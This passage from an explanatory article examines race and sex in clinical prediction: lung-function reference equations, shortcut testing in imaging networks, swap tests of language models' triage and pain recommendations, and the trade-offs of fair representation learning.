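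These shares follow from which groups the average includes, not from evidence about exposure. Suppose four equally weighted groups have expected volumes of 4.0, 3.4, 3.62 and 4.06 litres. Their average is 3.77, which implies a share of 62% for the second group and 39% for the third. Without the fourth group, the average would be 3.67 and the second group's share would drop to 46%, even though nobody's exposure had changed.

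The averaged equation also lowers the expected volume for white patients, from 4.0 litres to 3.77 in the example, and unequal exposure can't justify that. If exposure explains 62% of the gap, the right values are 3.77 litres for Black patients and 4.0 for white patients. Under the averaged equation, a white patient who blows out 3.1 litres would go from 78% of the expected volume to 82%, and might seem healthy when they are not. Within this decomposition, a single expected volume is right for both groups only if exposure explains the whole gap, and that volume would be 4.0 litres.

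### How large is the real share?

An earlier analysis of the same survey, by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, attributed much less of the FEV1 gap to social conditions, at 26.3% of the gap between Black and white adults and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white adults. The table applies several shares to the invented volumes, for a Black patient who blows out 2.95 litres. Doctors typically regard 80% of the expected volume as the bottom of the normal range.

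| Share of the gap due to exposure | Expected volume (litres) | Patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (race-specific equation) | 3.40 | 87% |
| 26.3% (survey estimate) | 3.56 | 83% |
| 62% (implied by GLI-Global) | 3.77 | 78% |
| 100% (equation for white patients) | 4.00 | 74% |

This patient is healthy if the survey estimate is right and impaired if the share implied by GLI-Global is right. The survey estimate may be too low, however. A survey that examines people once can record their present income but little about the air they breathed as children or their mothers' nutrition during pregnancy, and both can affect how lungs grow. The 6.6% for Asian adults may be especially unreliable, because many of them grew up in other countries and their present income is a poor guide to their childhood conditions.

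The estimates could also be too high. People with weak lungs may earn less because of them, in which case adjusting for income would wrongly attribute their lung loss to poverty. The calculation also assumes that the effects of natural differences and harmful exposures add up. If an inherited trait made some people's lungs more vulnerable to smoke, their loss would require both the trait and the smoke, and no fixed share could be attributed to either.

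The true share among Black adults could be 62% only if exposures the survey missed explain about half of the gap it left unexplained. That is possible, but no study has shown it. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, accept that shared genes and environments may both explain some of the differences between populations. According to the National Academies presentation, differences in body shape are too small to explain the gap and may themselves partly reflect the environment. Body shape was once a popular explanation because people with longer legs for their height have shorter chests.

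*Explaining ethnic disparities in lung function among young adults* (Saad, Patel and colleagues, 2017) compared 112 white and South Asian students at British universities. The two groups had similar birth weights and parental circumstances, yet their FVC still differed. This suggests that current family circumstances don't explain everything, but the study was a small pilot and didn't measure the gap between Black and white Americans. Nirav Bhakta, who co-chaired the American working group that recommended the new equation, told Harvard Public Health that "no one's ever done the work to figure out why" the gap exists.

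Someone could defend GLI-Global without accepting the 62% figure by arguing that missing lung disease is worse than raising a false alarm. That would be a reason to set the expected volume for Black patients on the high side, but it would also be a reason not to lower it for white patients, as GLI-Global does.

### Why predicting death can't settle the question

Testing the equations on healthy volunteers doesn't show which is right. A race-specific equation fits each group's volunteers better than an averaged one because its developers fitted it to similar people in that group instead of averaging across groups. If the volunteers in one group had breathed dirty air all their lives without developing a diagnosed disease, the race-specific equation would still fit them well and would count their reduced lung function as normal.

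Researchers have therefore tested whether the scores predict outcomes such as symptoms, hospital stays and deaths. *Reconsidering the Use of Race in Spirometry Interpretation* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in which race correction did not improve the prediction of lung disease events. In a larger comparison in 2024, the AUCs of the 2012 and 2022 equations differed by no more than about 0.01 for any of 11 outcomes.

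Adibi and Sadatsafavi showed that such tests prove little. They added an equation that is obviously wrong because it predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex, height or race. They compared the three equations in NHANES participants who had smoked, had a lung disease or had respiratory symptoms.

| Outcome | AUC, race-specific (2012) | AUC, averaged (2022) | AUC, same volume for everyone |
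|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The wrong equation predicted death by far the best, probably because of age. Older people have lower lung volumes and are more likely to die soon. An equation that doesn't adjust for age gives them low scores even when their lungs are healthy for their age, and those scores predict death well. The wrong equation had no such advantage in predicting wheezing, which depends less on age.

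Race can distort the comparison in the same way. Suppose Black people had naturally smaller but healthy lungs, and died earlier because of worse medical care. An equation that gave them lower scores would predict death better, even though it was wrong about their lungs. This could explain the averaged equation's small advantage over the race-specific one (0.640 against 0.604).

Other researchers tested whether the same lung volume carries the same risk in both groups, as sufficiency requires. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that Black and white Americans with the same FVC had the same risk of death. In a later study, Black participants' higher death rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for FVC in litres. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that sufficiency holds for scores from a single standard but not for race-specific scores. This is a good reason for doctors to prefer a single standard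 when estimating a patient's prognosis.

But it doesn't show which single standard is right. Expecting 3.77 litres from everyone of a given age, sex and height ranks them in the same order as expecting 4.0 litres. Both standards therefore satisfy sufficiency equally well, and they differ only in how many people they classify as ill.

Following patients' lungs over time addresses the question more directly. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) used tests of 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital between 1997 and 2020. Under GLI-Global, 19.2% of the Black patients moved from normal to abnormal and 15.0% of the white patients moved from abnormal to normal. The reclassified Black patients' FEV1 changed over time much like that of Black patients whose results were abnormal on both equations, and the reclassified white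 patients resembled those whose results were normal on both. The researchers conclude that the new labels are accurate. Their evidence avoids the problem of deaths from other causes, but it is convincing only to the extent that healthy and impaired lungs follow different courses. It also comes from one hospital's patients, not the general population.

### One score for medicine, work and compensation

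Doctors use a kidney equation's estimate directly, but they compare a lung equation's expected volume with the patient's measured volume. Lung scores therefore depend less on race when the equation includes it. Race-specific equations give scores with about the same distribution in every racial group, which satisfies independence. GLI-Global omits race, so its scores are lower on average for Black patients. Because the groups' lung volumes and outcomes differ, a score generally cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency.

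Which criterion matters more depends on the decision. For example, an American fire service standard disqualifies applicants who have had asthma if their FEV1 is below 90% of the expected volume. With the invented volumes, a Black applicant with past asthma and an FEV1 of 3.2 litres has 94% of the expected volume under the race-specific equation and 85% under the averaged one. A white applicant with the same history and an FEV1 of 3.5 litres has 88% and 93%. Switching to the averaged equation would therefore disqualify the Black applicant and let the white applicant pass.

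In 2024, researchers projected what would happen if all these decisions were based on GLI-Global instead of the 2012 equations. They scaled the NHANES results to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good test.

| Net change after the switch | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstructive impairment | +2.34 million (+141%) | −5.37 million (−69%) |
| Moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
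| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating for work | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The firefighting figures count working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work. Most of them will never apply to be firefighters, since the country has only about a million. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The size of the medical change also depends on what researchers count. In a different group of patients, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that the number of Black people with restriction, a narrower category than non-obstructive impairment, rose by nearly 40%.

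A lower score helps a person seeking treatment or compensation but harms one seeking a job. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration required a race adjustment in its cotton dust standard so that employers wouldn't turn away Black applicants for having smaller lung volumes.

The same kind of adjustment worked against Black workers who were already ill. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers in Baltimore out of a lawsuit over asbestos, arguing that they didn't meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. If the threshold is 80% of the expected volume, a white worker in the invented example qualifies as impaired at 3.2 litres, but a Black worker only at 2.72 litres. At those volumes, each has lost a fifth of a healthy volume if the gap is natural, but the Black worker has lost almost a third if exposure caused it. The judge rejected the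 company's argument in 1999.

In a study that a specialist described to HCPLive (2026), surgeons considering whether to remove part of a hypothetical patient's lung were less likely to operate when they saw race-neutral values. For a Black patient with lung cancer, the lower race-neutral score could mean losing a chance of recovery, or avoiding an operation that would leave too little lung function. The right decision depends on how patients with that lung volume fare after surgery, which surgeons can't learn from the volume expected in a healthy person.

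The effect on lung transplants was smaller. On the 2020 waiting list, GLI-Global would have moved Asian and Black candidates forward by an average of 21 places, shortening their wait by about four days, and moved Hispanic and white candidates back by about four places, lengthening theirs by one day. The allocation score introduced in 2023 no longer uses spirometry.

For employment, a score from either equation may indicate illness, but it doesn't show whether someone can do the job, such as carrying a hose up a staircase. The score adjusts for age, sex and height, so a short 60-year-old at 100% may move much less air than a tall 25-year-old at 75%. Khazanchi and colleagues report that early studies found differences of up to 150% between exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 and directly measured capacity. The 1974 asbestos study that proposed the race correction also found no racial difference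 in the breathing capacity that workers needed for a standard amount of exercise. An employer could test exercise capacity or the tasks of the job without assuming anything about race.

Khazanchi and colleagues want the authorities to encourage workers disadvantaged by the old equations to seek new ratings, much as the transplant network restored kidney patients' waiting time. They acknowledge that other workers will lose compensation under the new equation and suggest phasing it in. In July 2024, the panel behind the American Medical Association's impairment guide, which most states use for workers' compensation, accepted their proposal to adopt GLI-Global. But a year later the guide still recommended race-based equations, and some federal programmes, including the one for cotton dust, still required them. A Black textile worker could therefore have the same lung measurements rated abnormal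 at a hospital and normal at work.

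## How can one tell whether a model uses sex or race as a shortcut?

Anyone can see how a lung equation uses race by entering the same patient twice, changing only the race, and comparing the results. A neural network that reads X-rays has no race field to change, but it may still infer race from the image and rely on it. Researchers therefore test such networks indirectly by measuring how strongly they encode race, making that encoding stronger or weaker, and checking whether the pattern of errors also changes. Language models are simpler to test because researchers can edit the written cases they read.

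### What a network can read from an image

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) showed that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists normally can't do. They trained networks to predict the race that patients reported, and measured how well the networks recognised Black patients.

| Type of image | AUC for recognising Black patients |
|---|---|
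| Chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.96 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 |
| Mammogram | 0.84 |

On chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, the AUCs were still 0.96 to 0.98, so a quirk of one hospital's equipment can't explain the result. The researchers also tested other explanations. Body mass index (AUC 0.52 to 0.55) and breast density (0.54) predicted race hardly better than chance, and recorded diseases did only slightly better (0.57 to 0.61). Removing bone-density information from chest X-rays left AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96. The signal seems to be spread over the whole image, and it persists despite cropping and added noise. A radiologist looking at the same images therefore can't tell whether a network is treating Black patients differently.

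### Why encoding does not prove reliance

Banerjee and colleagues trained those networks to recognise race, but a network trained only to detect disease may encode race too. Researchers check this by freezing the rest of the network and training a new final layer, called a probe, to predict the attribute. Banerjee and colleagues used probes to predict race with an AUC of 0.86 from a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, and 0.83 from one trained only to match images of the same patient.

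A probe can recover race even from a network with random weights, as Glocker and colleagues found, so recovering race from a trained network doesn't show that its disease prediction uses race. A network can encode race without using it, just as a doctor can know a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis.

### Shortcut testing, step by step

Brown and colleagues went further than the probe by varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether fairness changes as a result. They applied this test mainly to age, which is harder to judge than race because age is a real cause of many diseases.

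1. Take a network whose shared layers turn an image into features and whose final layer, or head, predicts a disease. Add a second head that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
2. Train both heads together. Training changes a network in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. The shared layers follow the disease gradient plus λ times the age gradient. If λ is positive, they learn to encode age more strongly. If λ is negative, the age gradient is reversed, and they learn features that make age harder to predict. If λ is zero, the second head has no influence.
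3. Repeat this with 25 values of λ and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
4. Measure each model's accuracy, its unfairness and, with a probe, how strongly it encodes age.
5. Calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models.

Unfairness should rise and fall with how strongly the model encodes age if its disease predictions rely on age in a way that affects fairness, but not if the encoding is incidental.

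Their measure of unfairness is based on separation, the criterion that error rates should be equal across groups. They estimated how the odds of a positive prediction change with age, separately among patients with and without the disease, and averaged the sizes of the two trends. A score of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of age, since e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105.

Their main example was effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in a public collection of chest X-rays. Patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without it. The researchers also made a biased version of the training data by leaving out many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In a second, balanced version, the two groups had similar ages. They then applied the test to race and enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly), and to age and acne.

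| Condition and attribute | Link in the training data | Correlation between measured encoding and unfairness | Shortcut detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3-year age gap | −0.224 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 11-year age gap | −0.668 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | Almost none | 0.116 (not significant) | No |
| Cardiomegaly and race | Not altered | 0.469 | Yes |
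| Acne and age | 19-year age gap | −0.177 (not significant) | No |

The correlations are negative for age and positive for race only because the researchers measured encoding differently. For age they used the probe's average error in years, which is lower when encoding is stronger, and for race they used the AUC, which is higher. In both cases, models with stronger encoding were less fair.

Accuracy alone can't reveal a shortcut. With the biased data, the average AUC for effusion rose from 0.882 to 0.901 because age gave the network more information about who had the disease. But the researchers had created the age gap that made this gain possible, and the gain would disappear in a clinic without that gap. For cardiomegaly, by contrast, some of the altered models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original model's reliance on race had brought little benefit.

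The effusion results also give the clearest evidence that a probe isn't enough. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, Brown and colleagues found an average unfairness score of 0.0016 with balanced training data and 0.0384 with biased data. These scores correspond to changes in the odds of about 1.6% and 47% per decade of age.

### What shortcut testing can't show

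The test can detect a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. It uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If unfairness rose steadily from 0.0100 to 0.0101 as encoding increased, the correlation would be perfect, but the shortcut would be too small to matter.

Results classed as "detected" and "not detected" can also differ only slightly. The correlation for acne (−0.177, p = 0.07) is close to the one for effusion in the original data (−0.224, p = 0.02). With twice as many models, a correlation of −0.177 would have been significant too. The acne result is therefore better evidence that any shortcut was weak than that there was none.

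The test also can't show whether age or race causes a disease, or why either is linked to it in the data. A network that used sex correctly to predict breast cancer could produce the same correlation as a shortcut. The more strongly it encoded sex, the lower its predicted risks for men would be, and the more male cancers it would miss at a fixed threshold. Unfairness, as measured by separation, would therefore rise with encoding. Under Brown and colleagues' definition, this wouldn't be a shortcut, because using sex would also make the predictions much better. Anyone using the test therefore has to look at accuracy as well as the correlation.

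A model may still be unfair when the test finds no shortcut. The acne models missed far more cases in older patients, however strongly they encoded age. Brown and colleagues suggest that such gaps may also arise because a condition looks different in one group, because the training data contain too few examples from that group, or because its diagnoses are less reliable. Each cause would need a different remedy, such as collecting more images of older patients with acne if there are too few.

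The test also needs models that vary widely enough in how strongly they encode sex or race, and enough patients in every group to measure fairness well. With few patients, chance differences in error rates could hide a shortcut or look like one.

### Does stronger encoding mean a larger gap?

*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict the finding that encoding is a poor guide to fairness. The researchers trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from a Boston hospital, using different settings and training methods. For each model, they measured encoding with a probe and calculated the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease.

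The models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation (R) was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

Both findings can hold because they come from different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models that had learned the same task from the same data. Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made this kind of comparison with the original and biased effusion data. When they compared models trained on different data, how strongly a model encoded age no longer indicated how much it used age as a shortcut. If age and effusion are unrelated in the training data, using age doesn't improve a network's predictions, however strongly the network encodes it. If they are closely related, the same encoding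 can do a lot of harm. A probe is therefore more useful for choosing between versions of one model than for deciding whether a single model uses a shortcut.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence of cause and effect than they appear. Yang and colleagues compared models that differed in several training settings at once, whereas Brown and colleagues changed the encoding deliberately. A setting such as the learning rate could affect both encoding and fairness without one causing the other.

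Kim and colleagues' results from Boston X-rays are another reason for caution, because subtracting race from the features barely changed the gap between racial groups in how well the models ranked patients. But a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more disease in one of them at a given threshold.

### Testing at other hospitals and with reversed data

A shortcut can fail in a new setting, which is a reason to test the model elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in 3 others the relationship was weak.

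Researchers trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy chests. At Stanford, it wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford, which left a gap of 3.2 points between the sexes. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will be fair to its own patients because the developer found it fair elsewhere.

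Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model for other hospitals. On average across 42 comparisons, the models that encoded the attribute least had smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. This suggests that strong encoding is a useful warning sign, but not that less encoding is always better. Yang and colleagues make an exception for attributes that are causes of the disease, such as sex in breast cancer.

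Researchers can also change the setting on purpose. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) did this with brain MRI scans and Alzheimer's disease in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*. They first showed that networks could recognise sex and race from the scans. The F1 scores were 0.87 to 0.94 for sex, 0.97 to 0.99 for white participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants. The F1 score has a maximum of 1 and combines how many members of a group a network finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group.

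They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's on skewed data. In the training set, most of the patients with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other, and the test set had the opposite pattern. This reversal would make a network do worse only if it had learned to use sex rather than relying on signs of the disease alone. Performance did fall, especially in recognising Alzheimer's. It fell less when the researchers skewed the data by race, but they had too few Black participants to create as strong a skew.

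To check that the networks were using sex, Achara and colleagues compared heat maps of the brain regions that influenced each prediction. The regions that became more important after skewed training were often the ones a network used to recognise sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. For race, the correlations were only 0.32 and 0.08. Part of this overlap comes from the method, which subtracts the same baseline map from both sides of the comparison. In a stricter test that allowed for this, the link was significant in only three of the six comparisons.

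The experiment shows that networks can learn sex-based shortcuts from brain scans when the training data are skewed to link sex strongly with diagnosis. It doesn't show how often they do so with ordinary data, where that link is usually much weaker.

### Swapping the patient's sex or race in a written case

Hospitals are starting to use large language models, which can read a written case and suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Researchers usually test these models with a swap test, also called counterfactual prompting. They give the model the same case twice, changing only the stated sex or race, and compare the two answers. This directly measures how much the model relies on that detail.

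The main difficulty is that language models also change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence without changing the sex, it changed 14.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' sex and to writing style. After they accounted for the effect of rewording, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Their method can detect real bias, since it found a clear effect of gender when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

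A count of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret without such a comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic description to the start of a case changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). The descriptions were deliberately artificial, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the answers changed because of the patient's identity or because any extra words would have changed them.

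The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should favour women and men equally often. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases from a Boston hospital on a five-level scale. They used 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. They also tried "blinding" the models by removing the name, age, sex and pronouns from the cases.

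| Model | Pairs with different ratings | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was | Net share of pairs that disadvantaged the woman (calculated) | Pairs with different ratings after blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5% | 13.5% |
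| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8% | 63.5% |

After blinding, the two cases in a pair should be identical, so the differences in the last column are presumably noise. Most of Nemotron's 43.8% is probably instability, although it looks like the worst bias in the table, and the small net effect favoured women. DeepSeek changed far fewer ratings than Nemotron but is the clearest case of reliance on sex. It rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as it rated the man less urgent, and the imbalance disappeared after blinding.

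A further check on DeepSeek supports this. Replacing the patient's name with another typical of the same sex and race changed 9.9% of its ratings, about equally in both directions. Changing only the stated sex changed 11.0%, and DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. The imbalance was largest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The study can't show which rating in a pair was right, but lower ratings for women with chest pain are worrying because hospitals already miss some heart attacks in women.

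An ordinary calibration check would not have revealed this. Among patients DeepSeek gave the same urgency level, the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Results for race and other labels

The largest recent test of language models on pain treatment found little sign of bias by race or sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 56 cases. They either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name, and compared each version with the same case about a white man. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that none of the 1,386 differences was significant. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a 10-point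 scale.

The results for opioids were less precise. In 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. With a less strict correction, six differences were significant, all toward higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white man, the share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

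A swap test can miss a model's reliance on sex or race when other details in the case determine its answer. In a pilot version of the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those models' ratings could not have shown bias, even if they would have done so without the score.

Tests with more kinds of labels have found larger effects, especially in mental health care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed in labels such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment six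 to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

Newer systems have not consistently done better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while the older GPT-4o had recommended it for 41% to 73% of patients in comparable groups.

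*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports a similar test of OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across labels. But it recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses when the case had no label, 47% when the patient was a Black transgender woman, and 78% to 87% when the patient was homeless.

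These differences are too large to be noise. They don't contradict the pain study, which tested a different decision and varied only race and sex. Some of them may not be mistakes, since a group with more depression could reasonably get more screening. But a higher rate of depression would hardly justify screening every member of a group who comes to an emergency department, regardless of their complaint.

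A test that finds no effect may be too small to detect one. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses that OpenAI's consumer health tool gave to 60 cases. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the results were too uncertain to rule out differences that would matter to patients, according to the abstract quoted by Medical Brief.

### When a changed answer is correct

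A swap test shows whether a model relies on sex or race, but whether it should depends on the case. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians wrote cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis, so any consistent change is an error. Young and Matthews left 22 cases, such as problems with pregnancy or the prostate, out of their triage comparisons because swapping the sex would have made no sense.

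In other cases, the answer should change. Under the Scottish trial's thresholds, a troponin level of 20 ng/L indicates heart injury in a woman but not in a man. The same creatinine level also means a lower estimated kidney filtration rate for a woman than for a man of the same age. A model that ignored sex would pass any swap test that counted every change as bias, but it would get one patient in each pair wrong. The studies described here look only for models that use sex or race when they shouldn't.

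To test for both mistakes, researchers would need cases with a known correct answer for each version of the patient. They could also use swap tests to find out whether a model treats an attribute as a stand-in. Changing the patient's sex should change the estimate of kidney function if the case gives only a creatinine level, but not if it also gives a directly measured filtration rate. Similarly, a model might reasonably be quicker to suggest a Duffy-null test for a healthy Black patient with a low neutrophil count than for a white one. Once the case includes the result of that test, race should no longer affect how the model interprets the count. If it still does, the model is relying on race for information that the test result already provides.

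## Does removing demographic information make a model fairer?

Fair representation learning trains a network so that nobody can recover a patient's sex or race from its features, the numbers it computes from an image or a record. This is meant to address the risk that the network might use either one as a shortcut. Researchers have worked on the approach for more than a decade, but sex and race often carry real information about disease, and many of the methods fail to remove them.

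### Two meanings of removal

Let Z stand for the features, A for sex or race, and Y for the recorded diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues distinguish two goals that other researchers often run together:

- Marginal invariance, Z ⊥ A: the features have the same distribution in every group.
- Conditional invariance, Z ⊥ A | Y: the features have the same distribution among patients with the same diagnosis. Ill women match ill men and healthy women match healthy men, but women as a whole may still differ from men as a whole.

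The final layer calculates a patient's risk from the features alone, so groups with the same distribution of features also have the same distribution of predicted risks. Under marginal invariance, any threshold therefore flags the same share of women and men, which satisfies independence. Under conditional invariance, any threshold flags the same share of ill women and ill men, and the same share of healthy women and healthy men. Both sexes then have the same true and false positive rates, which satisfies separation.

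### Why equal flagging causes errors

Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 2% of another, and each group has 1,000 members. A perfect model would flag 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Marginal invariance rules this out because it requires the model to flag the same number in both.

| Flagged in each group | Fewest errors, group with 100 ill | Fewest errors, group with 20 ill | Total |
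|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 missed cases | 0 | 80 |
| 60 | 40 missed cases | 40 false alarms | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 false alarms | 80 |

The total is never below 80. If a share p of a group is ill and the model flags a share q, at least |p − q| of the group must get the wrong result. Adding the two groups' error rates gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|,

which is 8 percentage points here. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this bound holds for every possible model. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 4% or more, however good the data.

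If the flagging rates are only roughly equal, the bound falls by the difference between them. If a model flags 3 percentage points more of the first group, its errors must total at least 5 points. None of the 2,040 evaluations that Parikh and colleagues ran on tabular data fell below this version of the bound.

The overall error rate can hide harm to a small group. If the second group makes up 5% of patients and has all 80 false alarms per 1,000 members, the overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. The bound also counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which doctors rarely do. By the standard of UTICalc, the infant infection calculator, the 80 missed cases in the first row would be 49 times as bad as the 80 false alarms in the last row.

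### Which criteria each kind gives up

Marginal invariance also rules out equal error rates. The share of a group that a model flags is

prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate.

If both groups had the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, flagging the same share of each group would require 0.10t + 0.90f = 0.02t + 0.98f. This simplifies to t = f, so the model would flag healthy people at the same rate as ill people and be useless.

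Giving both groups the same distribution of scores also prevents a model from being calibrated within each group when the disease is more common in one of them. If the distributions were the same, and each score meant the same chance of disease in both groups, the disease would have to be equally common in both.

Conditional invariance avoids the first problem but not the second, because an imperfect model with equal error rates can't satisfy sufficiency when the disease is more common in one group. In Paulus and Kent's example, a model flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups. Of the people it flags, 31% are ill in the group where the disease is more common, compared with 8% in the other.

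When a disease is more common in one group, marginal invariance satisfies independence but not separation or sufficiency. Conditional invariance satisfies only separation. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance. Both are a problem for a doctor who relies on a predicted risk, because without sufficiency the same prediction can correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

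### The experiments of September 2026

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds in 1,800 training runs on tabular data and 60 on chest X-rays. The tabular data cover income, jobs, crime, credit and reoffending, so the X-ray results are more relevant to medicine.

The X-ray networks were built to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and enlarged hearts in images from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. To widen the difference in how common each condition was between the sexes, the researchers deleted half of the images of women with that condition. Afterward, 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's showed edema, while 8.5% and 16.0% showed an enlarged heart. The researchers then applied fair normalizing flows, which transform the features until the groups' distributions match. The table shows the results at the method's strongest setting, with edema before the slash and enlarged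 heart after it.

| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the disease | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| AUC for recovering sex | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| The same, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| Gap in share flagged (independence) | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
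| Gap in error rates (separation) | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Gap in share of flagged patients who are ill (sufficiency) | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.15 |
| Gap in share of unflagged patients who are healthy (sufficiency) | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

Neither method removed all the demographic information, but each lowered AUC by only about 0.01. Marginal invariance also halved the gap in error rates, which is consistent with the mathematics because the gap can shrink without reaching zero. At a milder setting, marginal invariance reduced the gap further, to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for enlarged hearts.

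A rough calculation suggests why the milder setting did better. If a model caught 75% of edema cases and wrongly flagged 25% of healthy patients in both sexes, it would flag about 5 percentage points more men than women, because men have more edema. The gap was 15 points for the ordinary network and only 1 point for the strongest setting, so error rates should be most equal at a setting between the two.

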